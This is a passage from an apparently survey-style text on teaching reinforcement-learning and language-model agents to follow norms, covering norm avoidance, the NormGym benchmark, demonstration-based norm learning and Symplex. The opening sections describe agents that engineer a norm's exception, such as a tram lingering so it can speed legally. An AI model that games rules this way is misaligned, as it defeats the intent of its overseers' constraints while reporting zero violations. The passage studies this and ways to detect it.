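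Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*, in which the agent arranges for a norm not to apply and then does what the norm forbids. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people did this by adopting a dog, partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks. Norm avoidance differs from tampering with labels, as an agent does when it turns off a sensor, because the taxi's labels are all correct and the exception really applies. The violation count is therefore correctly zero.

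A more careful definition of "late" would fix this case. Alcaraz doubts that careful drafting is enough in general, because designers have often missed conceptual flaws in software.

Not every use of an exception is avoidance. Alcaraz's examples allow two excuses:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm itself while lawfully pursuing another goal, which it could not have reached otherwise.

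(The formal definition, read literally, requires both excuses at once, but the examples accept either.)

To apply this idea, the agent also learns how likely each move is to lead to a norm's defeat. It is *responsible* for the defeat if it had another move that would have made the defeat less likely. The simplest remedy then ranks three aims: avoid violations, avoid breaching norms whose defeat the agent is responsible for, and earn reward. Two other, more complex versions also account for the agent's goals, so the designer must specify which states count as reaching a goal.

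Alcaraz tested the remedies on six small decision problems. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit when it is behind schedule, so it waits at a stop to collect more passengers, falls behind and then speeds. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six cases. With the simplest remedy, the agent behaved correctly in four, and with the most complex, in all six. But Alcaraz built the cases around the definition and decided which behaviour was correct, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the method implements the definition. Alcaraz did not test the taxi that waits for evening.

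A designer could detect such behaviour by also counting the times the agent does what a defeated norm forbids. For the nine-move trip in Taxi-B, this count would be nine, while the violation count would stay at zero. A high count doesn't prove avoidance, since the taxi may really be late, but the designer can use it to decide which exceptions to examine.

### NormGym: finding out a hidden norm

Arguments can settle the exceptions to a norm, but someone still has to write the norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out an unwritten norm. The agent enters a simulated place, such as a café or a bank, where all six to ten agents, including the newcomer, are subject to the same hidden norm. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks that agent for one step.

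The benchmark contains 50 norms, all deliberately arbitrary so that a language model can't simply recall them from its training data.

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the left door. |
| procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on turns divisible by three. |
| coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag. |
| allocation | 11 | Agents in orange, green and blue shirts must each use a different door. |

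The newcomer first has 200 steps to act and to watch the others, at least one of whom breaks the norm. A newcomer that is a language model also writes down its current guess at the norm during these steps, and can't revise it in the tests that follow. In the tests, the newcomer has to reach two goals in order, such as the counter and then a door, without violating the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent that takes that route fails.

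### Penalties and pushes

An agent earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 20 for each violation. One violation therefore cancels the reward for both goals. A shortcut can save at most 10 points over the 100 steps of a test, which is less than the penalty for a violation. Collisions aside, an agent that knows a compliant route always earns more by taking it.

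The penalty for a single violation doesn't deter an agent that knows only a forbidden route. Reaching both goals in 20 steps with one violation earns $20 - 2 - 20 = -2$ points, while standing still for 100 steps earns −10. With two violations, the route earns −22 points, so standing still is better.

When two agents end up in the same cell, the program pushes one of them into a neighbouring cell. A push never counts as a violation, and only agents that chose to enter the cell are penalized for the collision. On Schmitt's frozen lake, by contrast, an accidental slide counts as much as a deliberate step. Counting accidents would do more damage in NormGym because the newcomer uses the red crosses as evidence, and a cross on a pushed agent would suggest a norm that doesn't exist.

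Read literally, the condition for a forbidden zone still applies after the pushed agent's next move, so the agent has one move to leave the zone.

### How the agents did

The table gives the percentage of tests in which an agent reached both goals without a violation. The "new layout" tests use the same norm in a different place.

| Agent | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
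| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| four smaller language models | 0 to 3.3 | 0 to 4.0 |
| DQN, two versions | 8.0 and 12.7 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| humans, best result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was about twice as successful when told the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm rather than following it. The human figure covers 25 of the norms and uses only the best performance on each, so it is a check that the tasks are solvable, not a typical human score.

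DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, was trained on each norm separately for a million steps. One version of DQN completed every task when trained without penalties for violations or collisions, but with the penalties, its task success on the familiar layout fell to 10.7%. It may have learned that acting was too risky, much like the merchant that circled near its home when dangerous areas were banned.

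The language models learned mostly by breaking the norm themselves. Their guesses improved less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed norm without penalty, but revised its guess only after it was penalised itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own violations.

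This is a serious weakness if the unwritten norm concerns safety, because the agent has to do the harmful thing before it learns not to. Training has helped little so far. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on some of the norms and tested it on other norms from the same family. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from the behaviour of others.

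NormGym is also easier than a real workplace in some ways, because the norm never changes and every violation brings an immediate, public and correct sanction. Real bystanders often say nothing, and an agent that learns only from sanctions would take their silence as approval.

### Copying agents that comply

An agent can avoid learning through its own violations if it has demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use a simulated supermarket in which the agent first has to fetch a basket. The learner applies three rules to each location:

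1. If the demonstrators always took the same action there, that action is obligatory.
2. If they took different actions, each of those actions is permitted.
3. Every action that nobody took is forbidden.

The third rule reverses the default of a written list, which allows whatever it doesn't mention. If lava appeared in the supermarket and all the demonstrators walked round it, the learner would avoid it too, even if nobody had written a norm about lava.

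From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 relevant locations. This left it little to learn, so it reached the basket almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. The learner also committed no violations during training. On the full shopping task, an ordinary agent sometimes committed more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

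A second algorithm looks for more general duties by comparing complete shopping trips. It finds places common to all the trips and checks which facts changed between them. From two trips with different shopping lists, it derived duties to get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave.

These results are weaker evidence about unwritten norms than they seem. The demonstrators were Q-learning agents, and at least in the basket task they had trained with a penalty for every violation of a written list of norms, including those against shoplifting, collisions and blocking the exit. The learner therefore recovered behaviour that a list had already shaped. The basket-task demonstrations also all came from one trained agent, which would tend to do the same thing in the same place, so many of the 278 "obligations" may just be that agent's habits.

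Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the learner can mistake the best action for a duty. Alcaraz makes the same objection, using the example of people who take the lift to the tenth floor. They aren't obliged to avoid the stairs, but the learner would infer that they are.

The learner also has no instructions for situations that the demonstrators never encountered. Scheutz and Little assume that every action succeeds, but if the floor were slippery, the agent could slide to a location where every action is forbidden and have no instructions for getting back. The learner can't learn contrary-to-duty norms, which apply after another norm has been violated, from demonstrations that contain no violations.

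### Rules that carry over

The obligations in the supermarket also belong to one floor plan. A more general rule would apply elsewhere, and Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, describe a way to learn such rules in a traffic simulation. Their system repeats four steps:

1. A deep Q-learning agent learns to reach its goal.
2. The system finds an action that the agent prefers but that the expert drivers never took.
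3. A second program looks for a general logical rule that covers this action and similar ones.
4. The system adds a penalty for breaking the rule, and the agent trains again.

The rules it learned include "stay on the road" and "don't enter a junction on red". "Stay on the road" makes sense on any map that labels its roads, unlike a list of forbidden moves at particular coordinates. Deane and Ray cite this in favor of their approach, but they report no success rates and no test of rules learned on one map and applied unchanged to another.

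Their main example instead shows the system learning an additional rule. They gave it new expert demonstrations on a 10-by-10 grid with a pothole in the road. It learned a rule against driving into the pothole, with a larger penalty than the one for leaving the road. The car therefore drove off the road, round the pothole and back. If "stay on the road" had been an absolute constraint, the car would have been stuck.

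But the pothole rule has the larger penalty because it is newer, not because it is more important. If the system had learned about potholes first, "stay on the road" might have had the larger penalty, and the car might have driven through the pothole. The detour still counts as a violation of "stay on the road", because the system has learned a stronger competing norm rather than an exception. A person can correct this by pointing the program towards a rule that mentions potholes, but only after noticing the problem.

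### Errors and silences in the demonstrations

A learned norm can be no better than the behaviour it was learned from. Under Scheutz and Little's rules, a single deviation turns an obligation into a choice. If 999 shoppers go to the checkout from a certain spot and one leaves without paying, both actions become permitted there. Requiring an action to occur more often before it counts as permitted would keep occasional theft from changing the norm, but it would also discard rare legitimate exceptions, such as running for the exit during a fire.

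Even honest demonstrators may follow different norms. Alcaraz's program ARIA takes a known norm and learns a graph of its exceptions from past decisions. It averaged 91.5% accuracy on six standard datasets, none of them about norms, and reached 98.4% on a version of a dataset about moral dilemmas. But if two groups in the data disagree about an exception, ARIA may produce a graph that matches neither group's view. Alcaraz leaves separating such groups to future work. People may also expect a robot to behave differently from a person, so a robot that copied human behaviour accurately could still learn the wrong norms.

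These errors are harder to find than those in a written list, because no author can explain what a learned norm was meant to achieve. The difficulty depends on the form of the norm. A reviewer can read one of Symplex's rules and ask about potholes. Checking 278 obligations for 278 locations takes much longer, and the reviewer has to work out which are norms and which are only convenient routes. The sentence a language model writes in NormGym is the easiest to read, but the reviewer still has to test whether the model acts on it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one test in ten even when told the correct norm.
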